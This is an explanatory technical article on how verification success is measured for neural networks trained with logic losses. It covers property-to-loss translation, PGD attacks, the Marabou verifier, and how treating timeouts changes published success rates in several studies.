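# How verification success is measured and reported for neural networks trained with logic losses

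## Training with a logic loss and checking the result with a verifier

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in a set of examples. This procedure does not ensure that the network satisfies a rule its designers need, such as "a slight change to the picture must not change the answer". Most networks trained on data alone break such rules for some inputs. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, ran a proof tool on accurate networks of this kind and obtained proofs for at most 1.5% of the test images.

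Since the second half of the 2010s, researchers have tried to fix this by adding a second term to the loss that penalises violations of the rule. They then run a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that the rule holds, on the trained network. Papers usually report the percentage of cases proved, next to the percentage for a baseline network trained without the extra term. Working through the whole procedure once, with numbers small enough to check by hand, helps show what such a percentage means.

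### Stating the property

Researchers call the rule a property, a constraint or a specification. It usually has the form "for every input x' in the epsilon-ball around x, the condition P holds". The input x is known, such as a test image, and the epsilon-ball B(x, ε) is the set of all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 coordinates. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, all the pixels can change at once, each independently getting lighter or darker by up to 0.1. The "ball" is geometrically a cube, and it contains far too many images to test one by one.

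The condition P constrains the network's outputs. It may require that the correct class keep the highest score, or that no output move by more than a fixed amount, and it can have several parts. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a small gliding drone whose single output sets the position of the centre of mass. One of their properties requires that output to stay between 0.184 and 0.19 whenever the drone is near its intended path and at a suitable pitch angle. The input region for this property is a box with separate bounds for each sensor reading, which generalises the epsilon-ball.

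### Turning the property into a loss

Take rounder numbers and require the output y to lie between 5 and 10. As logic this reads "5 ≤ y and y ≤ 10", which is either true or false, and training cannot do much with a bare true or false. It needs a quantity that shrinks as the network gets closer to compliance. A differentiable logic is a rule for translating formulas into such quantities. The best-known one comes from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, and it works like this:

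- An inequality a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which the inequality fails.
- "And" becomes a sum.
- "Or" becomes a product.

The example therefore becomes max(5 − y, 0) + max(y − 10, 0). For an output of 12, the first term is 0 and the second is 2, so the loss is 2. The loss is 0.5 for an output of 10.5 and 0 for an output of 7. A product works for "or" because it is zero when at least one factor is zero, just as an "or" is true when at least one side is true.

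Fischer and colleagues proved that the loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0 in training, and that the theorem does not explain why a low but nonzero loss should go with better compliance. The theorem also concerns the formula only at given values, so a loss of 0 at one input shows that this input complies, but not that every input in the ball does, as the property requires.

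Alternatives to DL2 include fuzzy logics, which grade truth from 0 to 1 and define the loss as 1 minus the degree of truth. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, proposed another logic, in which the loss keeps falling below 0 as the property holds by a larger margin.

### Searching the ball for a violation

Training can't evaluate the loss at every point of the ball, so it searches for a point where the loss is high and updates the network using that point. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball, computes how the loss would change if each input coordinate moved a little, and takes a step in a direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process from there.

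Suppose the network has a single input and its output near x is y = 9 + 20d, where d is the distance moved from x and the ball around x has radius ε = 0.1. The property 5 ≤ y ≤ 10 holds at x, where the output is 9, but fails at the right-hand edge of the ball, where it is 11. Fischer and colleagues search for a violation by minimising the loss of the negated property, "y < 5 or y > 10". Apart from a small extra term at exact equality, that loss is max(y − 5, 0) · max(10 − y, 0). At y = 9 it equals 4 · 1 = 4, and it falls as y rises, so the search moves right. With steps of 0.04, it reaches an output of 9.8 and then one of 10.6, where the negated loss is 0 and the search finds a violation.

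Other studies search by maximising the loss of the property itself, and in this example the choice matters a good deal. At y = 9 the DL2 loss is 0 and stays 0 for small moves in either direction, so the search has no slope to follow and stays where it started. Starting further right, for example at d = 0.07, would give an output of 10.4 and a usable slope. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, therefore restarted their search from between 3 and 70 random points. They also used Auto-PGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its step size, because plain PGD often fails when its settings are poor. If a search finds no violation, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak to find one.

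The total training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the labelled example and the logic loss at the violating point that the search found. In the toy case, the logic loss at the output of 10.6 is 0.6, and the optimiser changes the network's weights slightly to lower the total. Any improvement at the even worse point at the edge of the ball is only indirect. The search and update are repeated for every batch of examples, which makes training much slower. For one robustness property on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Fischer and colleagues report that a pass through the training data went from about 14 seconds to 866.

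Researchers also have to choose how to weight the logic loss against the ordinary loss. Casadio and colleagues gave the ordinary loss a weight of 1 and the logic loss a weight of 0.2, while in the two more recent comparisons of logics the balance adjusts automatically during training.

### What the verifier does

After training, the weights are fixed and the verifier answers queries, each made up of one network, one input region and one output condition. By convention the condition describes the *bad* outcome, and the verifier searches the region for any input that produces it. The toy property needs two queries, one for outputs below 5 and one for outputs above 10. For the first, the verifier reports that no such input exists, which proves that half of the property. For the second, it returns an input, such as the one at the edge with output 11, and this one counterexample refutes the whole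 property. If training had flattened the function to 9 + 8d, the outputs would run from 8.2 to 9.8, so neither search would find a counterexample and the property would be proved.

PGD also looks for bad inputs, but the verifier accounts for the entire region. Many networks consist of units that either pass a value on or output zero. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is a linear function that ordinary algebra can handle. A verifier such as Marabou, which most of the studies here use, works through the possible on-off patterns and uses bounds on the values to discard many at once. The number of patterns can double with every unit, and the problem is NP-complete, so some queries take too long to be practical.

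A query therefore has three possible outcomes:

- Proved: no input in the region violates the property.
- Refuted: the verifier returns a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.
- Unresolved: the verifier runs out of time, answers "unknown" or stops with an error. Some verifiers, called incomplete, may give up on a query however long they have.

The computation needed for verification also affects which networks get verified. Casadio and colleagues cut the hidden layer from 100 units to 30 before they used Marabou. Their attack and proof results therefore come from networks of different sizes, so subtracting one from the other would not give a valid comparison.

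If the proof fails, the natural response is to retrain the network and try again. Researchers call this continuous verification, and *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop between training and verification. Ideally, the same formula serves as a loss during training and as a query to the verifier afterwards.

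### Three ways to score a network

Casadio and colleagues used separate metrics for whether a network satisfies the property, how easily an attacker can find a violation, and how often an ordinary user would run into one. Here, X is a set of inputs, |X| is its size, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs whose whole ball complies:

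CSat = (1/|X|) · Σ 1{P(x') for every x' in B(x, ε)}, summed over x in X.

Constraint security is the share of inputs for which an attack A, normally PGD, ends at a point that complies:

CSec = (1/|X|) · Σ 1{P(A(x))}, summed over x in X.

Constraint accuracy draws n random points from each ball, a set S(x, n), and averages the share that comply:

CAcc = (1/|X|) · Σ (1/n) · Σ 1{P(x')}, with the outer sum over x in X and the inner sum over x' in S(x, n).

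Before retraining, the toy network violates the property on the quarter of the ball where d exceeds 0.05. Its constraint accuracy is about 75%, but its constraint satisfaction is 0. Its constraint security is also 0 if the attack finds a violation.

The contrast is much larger with more inputs. If the same sensitivity is spread evenly over 784 pixels, the output still reaches 11 when every pixel moves up by 0.1. Random movements, however, largely cancel, and the output at a random point typically lies within about 0.04 of 9. A violation would need a deviation about 24 times larger, so random sampling will in practice never find one. This is why Casadio and colleagues called constraint accuracy "deceivingly high" and left it out of their detailed discussion, having measured 100% and over 98% on two robustness properties. In the 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, which draws one random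 point per image, the MNIST baseline complied at 79.41% of random points but at only 0.02% of the points that the attack found.

Constraint security is much more informative, but it errs in a known direction. If the property truly holds on a ball, there is no violation to find, so the attack must fail and the input counts as secure. If the property does not hold, the attack may still miss the violation, and the input counts as secure all the same. The score can only be too high. Proofs err the other way. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, so every proved case is a true one, but some true cases may remain unresolved. For the same network, inputs, property and ε this gives

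proved share ≤ true constraint satisfaction ≤ constraint security.

If a property holds for 60 of 100 images, an attack that misses 25 of the 40 violations gives a constraint security of 85%, and a verifier that completes 45 proofs in time gives a proved share of 45%. Both figures are correct, but neither equals the true satisfaction rate of 60%. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) call constraint security "always an optimistic approximation" of satisfaction, and the gap was very large in most of their experiments.

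The size of the overestimate also depends on which loss guides the attack. A baseline has no logic loss, and in the 2026 study its attack used the loss of the newly proposed logic. Security scores for different networks are comparable only if the attacks on them were about equally strong, which is hard to determine from the scores.

The names of these measures can also mislead. Fischer and colleagues report "constraint accuracy" without giving a formula, and Casadio and colleagues point out that this is what they call constraint security, since an attack supplies the points. The DL2 results show constraint accuracy on MNIST rising from 0% to 99.96% for robustness within a ball. That figure measures resistance to PGD and should not be compared with a constraint accuracy from random sampling. Even within the DL2 results the label covers two things, because some of the properties only compare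 images already in the dataset, so there is nothing for an attack to search. "Constraint satisfaction" can mislead too, since Flinkow and colleagues use it in the drone study for results on random and attacked points, with no verifier involved.

### From a trained network to a published percentage

Even when a verifier did produce the number, the researchers had to settle at least the following before they could print it:

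- Which saved copy of the network to test. Fischer and colleagues took the copy from the last 25 passes through the data with the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy.
- Which property to verify. It may differ from the one in the training loss, or from the one that people actually want.
- How large to make ε, both in training and in verification.
- Which inputs to use, and how many. Casadio and colleagues verified 200 test images, and the 2024 comparison verified 500 of the 10,000 in MNIST.
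- Which verifier to run, and on which kinds of network it can give an answer.
- How long to let it run. Both comparisons of logics stopped after 30 seconds.
- What to do with unresolved cases. The 2024 comparison left timeouts out of its percentages, and the 2026 study gives them a column of their own.
- What to count as one case: an image, a query, a property or a whole network.
- What to compare with, and over how many training runs. The 2026 study averages five runs, and its baseline had neither a logic loss nor any training on attacked inputs.

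## Timeouts and unknown answers in the success rate

When a verifier runs out of time, it has not shown whether the property holds, so researchers must decide how to count that case in the success rate. In the 2024 comparison of logics by Flinkow and colleagues, this choice changes some success rates by more than 15 percentage points, even though the networks and proofs are the same.

### Three rates from one set of counts

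Let p, r and u be the shares of cases that the verifier proves, refutes and leaves unresolved, so that p + r + u = 1. Researchers can then report:

- the proved share, p
- the conditional rate, p/(p + r), which leaves unresolved cases out of the denominator
- the interval from p to p + u.

If the verifier is sound, the true rate is at least p. Each refuted case has a counterexample, so the true rate is at most 1 − r, which equals p + u. The counts alone give no reason to prefer one value between these bounds to another.

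Suppose a verifier proves 20 of 100 cases and refutes the other 80. The proved share and the conditional rate are both 20%, and the interval shrinks to that one value. Now suppose counterexamples become harder to find, and 60 of the 80 refutations turn into timeouts. The verifier still proves the same 20 cases, so the proved share stays at 20%, but the conditional rate rises to 20/40, or 50%. The interval now runs from 20% to 80%. A verifier that proves one case and leaves the other 99 undecided has a conditional rate of 100%.

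Timeouts can also lower the conditional rate. If 15 of the original 20 proofs time out and all 80 refutations remain, the rate falls to 5/85, or 5.9%. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on whether the verifier loses a larger share of the proofs or of the refutations.

The conditional rate is exactly right if the property holds as often among the unresolved cases as among the settled ones. The rate for all cases is then p + u · p/(p + r), which simplifies to p/(p + r). The conditional rate also always lies inside the interval, so it can't be wrong by more than u.

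The best of the three measures depends on what the reader wants to know. The proved share can rise only if the verifier finds more proofs. It suits someone who needs a guarantee before using a network, because an unresolved case gives them none. Program verification often treats unresolved cases the same way. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a language-model agent using program verifiers that stop after 30 or 90 seconds, depending on the tool. After a timeout, the agent receives the same verdict as for a program that failed to verify. The drawback of the proved share is that it depends on the verifier's speed as well as the network's quality, so a faster tool or a longer run would raise it without any change in the weights.

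The conditional rate is meant to remove the verifier's limits from the comparison, and it works well when there are few timeouts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares ways of finding circuits, parts of a network that account for its behaviour. "For fairness", it gives robustness figures only for batches on which the verifier reached an answer for the sampling-based method. The verifier had 45 seconds of search per query. In the main results, it timed out on 1% of instances for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 1.6% for traffic signs and 5% for the aircraft-taxiing network TaxiNet. Timeouts averaged 8.6% in one set of further TaxiNet tests. With 1% of cases missing, the conditional rate is at most one percentage point from the true rate, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. The error could be much larger in the 2024 comparison of logics, where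 up to 41% of the cases are missing.

The interval is valid as long as the verifier is sound and the counterexamples are genuine, but it can be too wide to rank the networks. It also covers only the cases that the researchers attempted. For a share near 15% of 500 images, sampling error adds roughly another three percentage points either way.

### The 2024 comparison with the timeouts put back

Flinkow and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST: a baseline, one with the DL2 loss and one with a fuzzy-logic loss. The property requires the score of the correct class to stay at or above 3.0 throughout the ε-ball. Training used ε = 0.4. They ran Marabou on 500 test images at five values of ε, with one query and a 30-second limit per image.

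Each percentage in their results comes with a fraction, such as 20.51% (73/356), and a footnote explains that the denominator excludes queries that timed out. This is good reporting practice because readers can work out the other counts. If Marabou settled 356 of the 500 images, 144 timed out. It proved 73 of the 356, so it refuted the other 283, assuming that every settled query without a proof produced a counterexample.

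| ε | Network | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Published conditional rate | Proved share | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | Baseline | 195 | 196 | 109 | 49.87% | 39.0% | 39.0–60.8% |
| 0.1 | DL2 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 99.80% | 99.0% | 99.0–99.8% |
| 0.1 | Fuzzy logic | 498 | 1 | 1 | 99.80% | 99.6% | 99.6–99.8% |
| 0.2 | Baseline | 3 | 441 | 56 | 0.68% | 0.6% | 0.6–11.8% |
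| 0.2 | DL2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 92.98% | 76.8% | 76.8–94.2% |
| 0.2 | Fuzzy logic | 368 | 29 | 103 | 92.70% | 73.6% | 73.6–94.2% |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | DL2 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 55.29% | 36.6% | 36.6–70.4% |
| 0.3 | Fuzzy logic | 157 | 144 | 199 | 52.16% | 31.4% | 31.4–71.2% |
| 0.35 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | DL2 | 117 | 228 | 155 | 33.91% | 23.4% | 23.4–54.4% |
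| 0.35 | Fuzzy logic | 84 | 225 | 191 | 27.18% | 16.8% | 16.8–55.0% |
| 0.4 | Baseline | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 20.51% | 14.6% | 14.6–43.4% |
| 0.4 | Fuzzy logic | 27 | 266 | 207 | 9.22% | 5.4% | 5.4–46.8% |

At ε = 0.4, the size used in training, DL2's proved share falls from 20.51% to 14.6% when all 500 images are counted, and fuzzy logic's falls from 9.22% to 5.4%. Both still improve on the baseline, whose true rate on these images is exactly 0 because Marabou refuted the property on every one.

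The ranking of DL2 and fuzzy logic is much less certain. At ε = 0.4, DL2's conditional rate and proved share are both more than twice those of fuzzy logic, but its interval (14.6% to 43.4%) lies entirely inside the interval for fuzzy logic (5.4% to 46.8%). The same kind of overlap occurs at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35.

The unresolved images could reverse the order of the two networks. If the property holds for the same fraction f of these images in both networks, then at ε = 0.4 DL2 has 73 + 144f compliant images and fuzzy logic has 27 + 207f. Fuzzy logic overtakes DL2 once f exceeds 46/63, or about 73%. That fraction is high, given that the property holds for only a fifth of DL2's settled images, but the counts don't exclude it. Lower fractions can also reverse the order if they differ between the networks. For example, if the property holds for 20% of DL2's unresolved images and 40% of fuzzy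 logic's, DL2 has about 102 compliant images and fuzzy logic has about 110.

Marabou still proved more cases for the DL2 network within 30 seconds, so someone choosing a network to certify with that tool and time limit could reasonably prefer DL2. It is unclear whether the DL2 network also complies on more images.

At ε = 0.1 the bias is reversed, and the published convention of leaving out timeouts makes training with a logic loss look less useful compared with the baseline. The baseline has 109 timeouts and DL2 only 4, so leaving them out raises the baseline's rate by almost 11 points and DL2's by less than one. The published gain is 49.9 points, but the gain in the proved share is 60.0 points.

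Differences need some care, however, because subtracting one lower limit from another does not give a lower limit for the difference. The smallest possible gain is DL2's lower limit minus the baseline's upper limit, and the largest is DL2's upper limit minus the baseline's lower limit. For DL2 against the baseline, in percentage points:

| ε | Gain in the published rate | Gain in the proved share | Possible range of the true gain |
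|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 49.9 | 60.0 | 38.2 to 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 | 65.0 to 93.6 |
| 0.3 | 55.3 | 36.6 | 36.6 to 70.4 |
| 0.35 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 23.4 to 54.4 |
| 0.4 | 20.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 to 43.4 |

From ε = 0.3 upwards, the baseline is known exactly, so the gain in the proved share is also the guaranteed minimum gain. This does not hold at 0.1 and 0.2. The 60.0-point gain at ε = 0.1 is close to the top of the possible range, so it would be a mistake to present it as a cautious correction of the published 49.9. The guaranteed minimum there is 38.2 points, which is still a large improvement.

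### Why timeouts are not random omissions

How long a query takes depends on the network, the size of the region and whether the property holds there, so the queries that time out are not a random sample. If they were, the conditional rate would be a fair estimate, and the missing cases would only make it less precise.

When counterexamples fill much of the ball, the verifier tends to find one quickly. This fits the baseline's results at ε = 0.3 and above, where Marabou found a counterexample for all 500 images without timing out. A proof can also be quick if the property holds by a wide margin, because rough bounds on the outputs are then enough. The DL2 network at ε = 0.1 has 495 proofs and 4 timeouts. The slow cases tend to be those where the property only just holds or fails only in a small part of the ball.

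Training with a logic loss moves cases between these groups. It removes the violations that are easiest to find, because the search feeds those back into training. An image that Marabou would have refuted in a second for the baseline may then be verified, or the search may time out. The counts are consistent with this explanation. As ε grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the baseline's timeouts fall from 109 to 56 and then to 0, while DL2's go from 4 to 87, 169, 155 and 144. The training method therefore affects which cases are left out of the success rate, and the published rates at ε = 0.4 cover 500 images for the baseline, 356 for DL2 and 293 for fuzzy logic.

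Some researchers train networks to be easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built around this effect. It uses a single architecture trained in three ways on three image datasets, with a deliberately short timeout. Two of the training methods aim to make networks easier to verify as well as more robust. If they succeed, two networks that comply equally often will have different numbers of timeouts, and the proved share will be higher for the one that is easier to verify. A user may want a network that is easier to verify, but its higher proved share doesn't mean that it complies more often.

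Not every unresolved case comes from a lack of time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that check a network's program code, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive answers in the benchmark came close to the limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many verifiers in effect reject the instance. The interval does not depend on why an answer is missing, so u should include rejections and crashes along with timeouts. Separate counts would still be more useful than one label for deciding what to do next, since more time would not help with a rejected instance.

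Comparing only images that the verifier settled for both networks would only partly fix the selection problem. Both networks would be judged on the same images, but the hard ones would still be left out, and an image can be hard for one network because training has brought that network close to satisfying the property there. The result would describe the easy images, and the two training methods may not differ on those.

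### A separate column for unknown answers

In their 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues report the proved share ("verified") and the unresolved share ("unknown") for each network, and the remainder is the refuted share. For each property, they choose the network with the highest product of prediction accuracy and proved share. Unknown answers therefore lower a network's score, but the table still reports them separately.

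The four properties in their main results are:

- Clothing/footwear: for a garment, the score of the correct class must be at least as high as that of every kind of footwear, and the other way round.
- Exactly-one: for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network must predict exactly one.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class must stay above a fixed threshold.
- Classification robustness: the correct class must keep the highest score.

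The table below gives the results for DL2 and for quantitative linear logic (QLL), which the study proposes. The values are percentages averaged over five training runs. The last column is the share of images on which an attack guided by the QLL loss found no violation.

| Property and dataset | Logic | Proved | Unknown | Proved + unknown | No violation found by attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
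| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 31.0 | 36.6 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | QLL | 87.2 | 12.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Exactly-one, dice | DL2 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 34.1 |
| Exactly-one, dice | QLL | 14.7 | 5.9 | 20.6 | 49.7 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 53.4 | 62.7 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | QLL | 93.4 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
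| Classification robustness, MNIST | DL2 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 36.8 | 23.1 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | QLL | 46.0 | 30.0 | 76.0 | 67.8 |

These two columns show that, for all four properties, QLL's proved share is higher than DL2's proved and unknown shares combined. QLL would therefore stay ahead on average even if every unknown case for DL2 complied and every unknown case for QLL failed. This ranking is much firmer than that of DL2 and fuzzy logic in the 2024 comparison, although the runs behind each average differ widely.

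The unknown column also shows differences between networks with 0.0% proved. For classification robustness on MNIST, the network trained with Gödel fuzzy logic has 0.0% proved and 0.4% unknown, so Marabou refuted the property in almost every case. For the same property on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, the network trained with DL2 also has 0.0% proved but 12.0% unknown, so it might satisfy the property on up to 12% of the tested images.

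The conditional rate would be most misleading where the results are best. For strong classification robustness on MNIST, Marabou proved 93.4% of the cases for QLL and refuted none. The conditional rate would be 100% because it excludes the 6.6% of cases that Marabou neither proved nor refuted.

Two columns are also better when a study averages several runs, because proved and unknown shares can be averaged, and the interval built from the averages is valid for the average true rate. Conditional rates don't combine this way. If one run has 10 proved, 10 refuted and 80 unresolved cases, and another has 10 proved and 90 refuted, their conditional rates are 50% and 10%. These average to 30%, but pooling the counts gives 20/120, or 16.7%. Anyone averaging conditional rates has to state which method they used, and a run that settled few cases can dominate the average if the rates are averaged directly.

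### Lowering the upper limit with an attack

An attack can lower the upper end of the interval for the success rate. If PGD finds a violating input for an image that the verifier left unresolved, that image counts as refuted.

For classification robustness on MNIST, for example, Marabou's answers put DL2's true success rate between 10.4% and 36.8%. The attack guided by the QLL loss succeeded on all but 23.1% of the images, which suggests a narrower range of 10.4% to 23.1%. The attack broke roughly 14 percentage points more of the images than Marabou refuted. Since Marabou left 26.4% unknown, this suggests that the property fails in around half of the unknown cases.

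The combination is not quite rigorous, because Flinkow and colleagues attacked the whole test set but verified only a fixed random subset. The subset may have had 100 images, since nearly all the verification averages on the two MNIST-style datasets are multiples of 0.2, which is what five runs on 100 images would produce. If so, chance alone could shift a share near 23% by about 8 points either way. The 23.1% is a firm upper limit for the average true rate on the test set, but only an estimate for the verified images.

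Researchers could avoid the problem by attacking the same images that they verify and reporting the share for which neither method found a violation. This share can be lower than the limit that either method gives alone, since the attack and the verifier may find violations on different images. Attacking first would also save time, because an image with a known violation doesn't need a verifier query.

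How useful this is depends on the attack. On the same DL2 networks, an attack using the DL2 loss left 70.4% of the images unbroken, which adds no information because Marabou's limit is far lower, at 36.8%. Even the QLL attack lowers the limit for only two of the four properties in the table. On the dice, it missed many violations that Marabou found, leaving 34.1% of the images unbroken for DL2 when at most 9.7% could comply.

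The 2024 comparison has a more extreme case. At ε = 0.4, the attack found no violation for the DL2 network on any test image, a constraint security of 100%, but Marabou refuted 283 of the network's 500 cases. Marabou's refutations limit the success rate to at most 43.4%, whereas the attack's upper limit of 100% rules nothing out. The fuzzy-logic network also had a constraint security of 100%, and Marabou refuted 266 of its cases.

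Flinkow and colleagues attribute the gap to weak attack settings and add that even a perfect search during training would give no formal guarantee. The DL2 loss is also flat wherever the property holds, which probably contributes to the gap. The 2026 results support this for the same kind of property, strong classification robustness. On MNIST, switching from the DL2 loss to the QLL loss lowered the constraint security of the same DL2 networks from 100.0% to 62.7%.

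The baseline in the 2024 comparison had a constraint security of 79.68%, although Marabou found violations in all 500 cases at the same ε. The attack probably missed most of these violations. Flinkow and colleagues instead attribute the high constraint security to the property, which a network can satisfy by giving every class a high score. That would explain the result only if the network really satisfied it.

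Results at other values of ε can also narrow the interval without further verifier runs. A counterexample in a small ball also lies in every larger ball around the same image, so if Marabou refuted an image at ε = 0.35 and timed out on it at 0.4, the image counts as refuted at 0.4. A proof for a large ball covers all the smaller ones. These inferences require the outcome for each image, because the totals don't show which images timed out.

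### What happens to the denominators in posters and slides

People who see results only on posters or slides miss the footnotes in the paper, and these formats have less room for such details. The group behind the two comparisons has published enough posters and slides to trace how it reported timeouts in them.

Flinkow and colleagues' poster for the 2024 comparison repeats the percentages with their fractions for ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It mentions the 30-second limit but not that the percentages exclude timeouts. A careful reader can infer this because the poster gives the number of images as 500 and the denominators are smaller. The poster omits ε = 0.1, the only value at which the published convention understates the gain over the baseline. A second poster, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025), has the same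 fractions and does not mention timeouts.

The fractions matter even more in a third poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025). It reports results for networks that read dice, using 69 test images and the rule that a network must not predict two opposite faces at once. The group's new logic has a verified satisfaction of 100% (66/66), while DL2 and the baseline both have 0% (0/49 and 0/66). The poster doesn't explain the missing images, which are presumably timeouts. Out of all 69 images, the new logic has a proved share of 95.7%. DL2's true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 29.0%, and the baseline's from 0% to 4.3%, so DL2's 0% is less certain than the baseline's. The new logic is clearly ahead in any case.

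*Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, an earlier conference paper by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (November 2024), reports prediction accuracy and constraint accuracy on traffic signs but no results from a verifier. It therefore has no denominators to check and can't serve as a second source for the verification percentages.

Two sets of slides from 2026 instead report a percentage with the number of timeouts as a superscript. The March set, *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026), gives 91.2% with 5 timeouts for the new logic on the dice at the largest ε. The slides don't give the number of test images, but the later paper on QLL gives 68 for its dice dataset, and 62/68 is 91.2%. Excluding the timeouts would leave 63 images, and no whole number of proofs out of 63 gives 91.2%. The March figure is therefore a proved share, with timeouts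 included in the denominator.

It is impossible to tell whether the success rates in the January slides include timeouts in the denominator. The slides, *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026), list 1.8% with 11 timeouts for a network trained with signal temporal logic (STL). Assuming 68 images again, one proof out of the 57 settled cases gives 1.8%, while one out of 68 gives 1.5%, which suggests that the rate excludes timeouts. But the same table lists 83.8% with one timeout for DL2 at a smaller ε, which fits 57 out of 68 and no fraction with a denominator of 67. For the STL network, the two conventions differ by only 0.3 percentage points. The 11 timeouts matter far more, because the true rate could be as high as about 18% if all of those cases would verify.

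## How long the verifier may run

Whether a case is left unresolved depends partly on the time limit. Flinkow and colleagues stopped Marabou after 30 seconds in both of their comparisons of logics, while other recent work on verification allows from 20 seconds to an hour per case. It therefore makes sense to treat the share of cases proved as a function p(T), where T is the time limit in seconds.

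A proof that takes 8 seconds counts under both a 10-second and a 300-second limit, so p(T) can't fall as the time limit T grows. The refuted share can't fall either, so the interval for the true rate can't widen.

### How two networks can change places

Suppose researchers run a verifier on two networks, A and B, using the same 100 images. The property holds for 50 images in network A and for 80 in network B. For A, 45 proofs take 5 seconds each and 5 take 900 seconds each. For B, 20 proofs take 5 seconds each, 50 take 100 seconds each and 10 take 900 seconds each. For each remaining image, the verifier finds a counterexample in one second.

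| Time limit | A: proved | A: unresolved | B: proved | B: unresolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 s | 45 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 300 s | 45 | 5 | 70 | 10 |
| 1,000 s | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

A leads by 25 points at 10 seconds, but the curves cross at 100 seconds and B leads by 25 points at 300. A paper that used the 10-second limit would recommend A's training method, although A complies on far fewer images. The intervals show that the ranking at 10 seconds is uncertain, since the true rate could be 45–50% for A and 20–80% for B. At 300 seconds the intervals are 45–50% and 70–80%, so B is clearly ahead.

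The reversal is possible because the proved share is a product of two things:

p(T) = s · F(T),

where s is the true satisfaction rate and F(T) is the fraction of compliant cases whose proof finishes within T seconds. At 10 seconds this gives 50% · 90% = 45% for A and 80% · 25% = 20% for B. Training with a logic loss can make the network comply more often, which raises s, or make its compliance easier to prove, which raises F(T).

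A single value of p(T) can't separate the two effects, but the refuted cases give a lower limit on F(T). Since s is at most 1 − r(T), where r(T) is the refuted share, F(T) must be at least p(T)/(1 − r(T)). In the 2024 comparison at ε = 0.4, F(30) is therefore at least 34% for the DL2 network and 12% for the fuzzy-logic network. These limits are weak, so DL2's lead at 30 seconds could still come entirely from proofs that are easier to find.

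Much longer limits don't always settle a ranking either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers built with certified training, which trains on computed bounds for the outputs over the whole ball. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. For one CIFAR-10 network it proved 66.04% of the cases and timed out on 6.58%, so the property could hold for between 66.04% and 72.62% of them. For a wider version of the same network it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. If the property holds for the same fraction of the timeouts in both, the wider network ranks higher when that fraction exceeds 74%. The other four networks form two more such pairs, and the ranges overlap in both, although none of the four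 has more than about 4% timeouts.

### What a longer limit would cost

Flinkow and colleagues report that verification for the 2024 comparison took 18 hours and 53 minutes. There were 7,500 queries, one for each combination of three networks, five values of ε and 500 images. The published fractions imply 1,425 timeouts: 165 for the baseline, 559 for DL2 and 701 for fuzzy logic. At 30 seconds each, the timeouts took about 11.9 hours. If the queries ran one at a time, that is 63% of the total, and the 6,075 settled queries took about 4 seconds each on average.

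A limit of 300 seconds would not affect the settled queries. It would add at most 270 seconds to each of the 1,425 others, or 107 hours in all, bringing the total to a little over five days on one desktop computer. The closest comparison, between DL2 and fuzzy logic at ε = 0.4, would take less time to settle. The two have 351 timeouts between them, and giving only those queries 300 seconds would add at most 26 hours.

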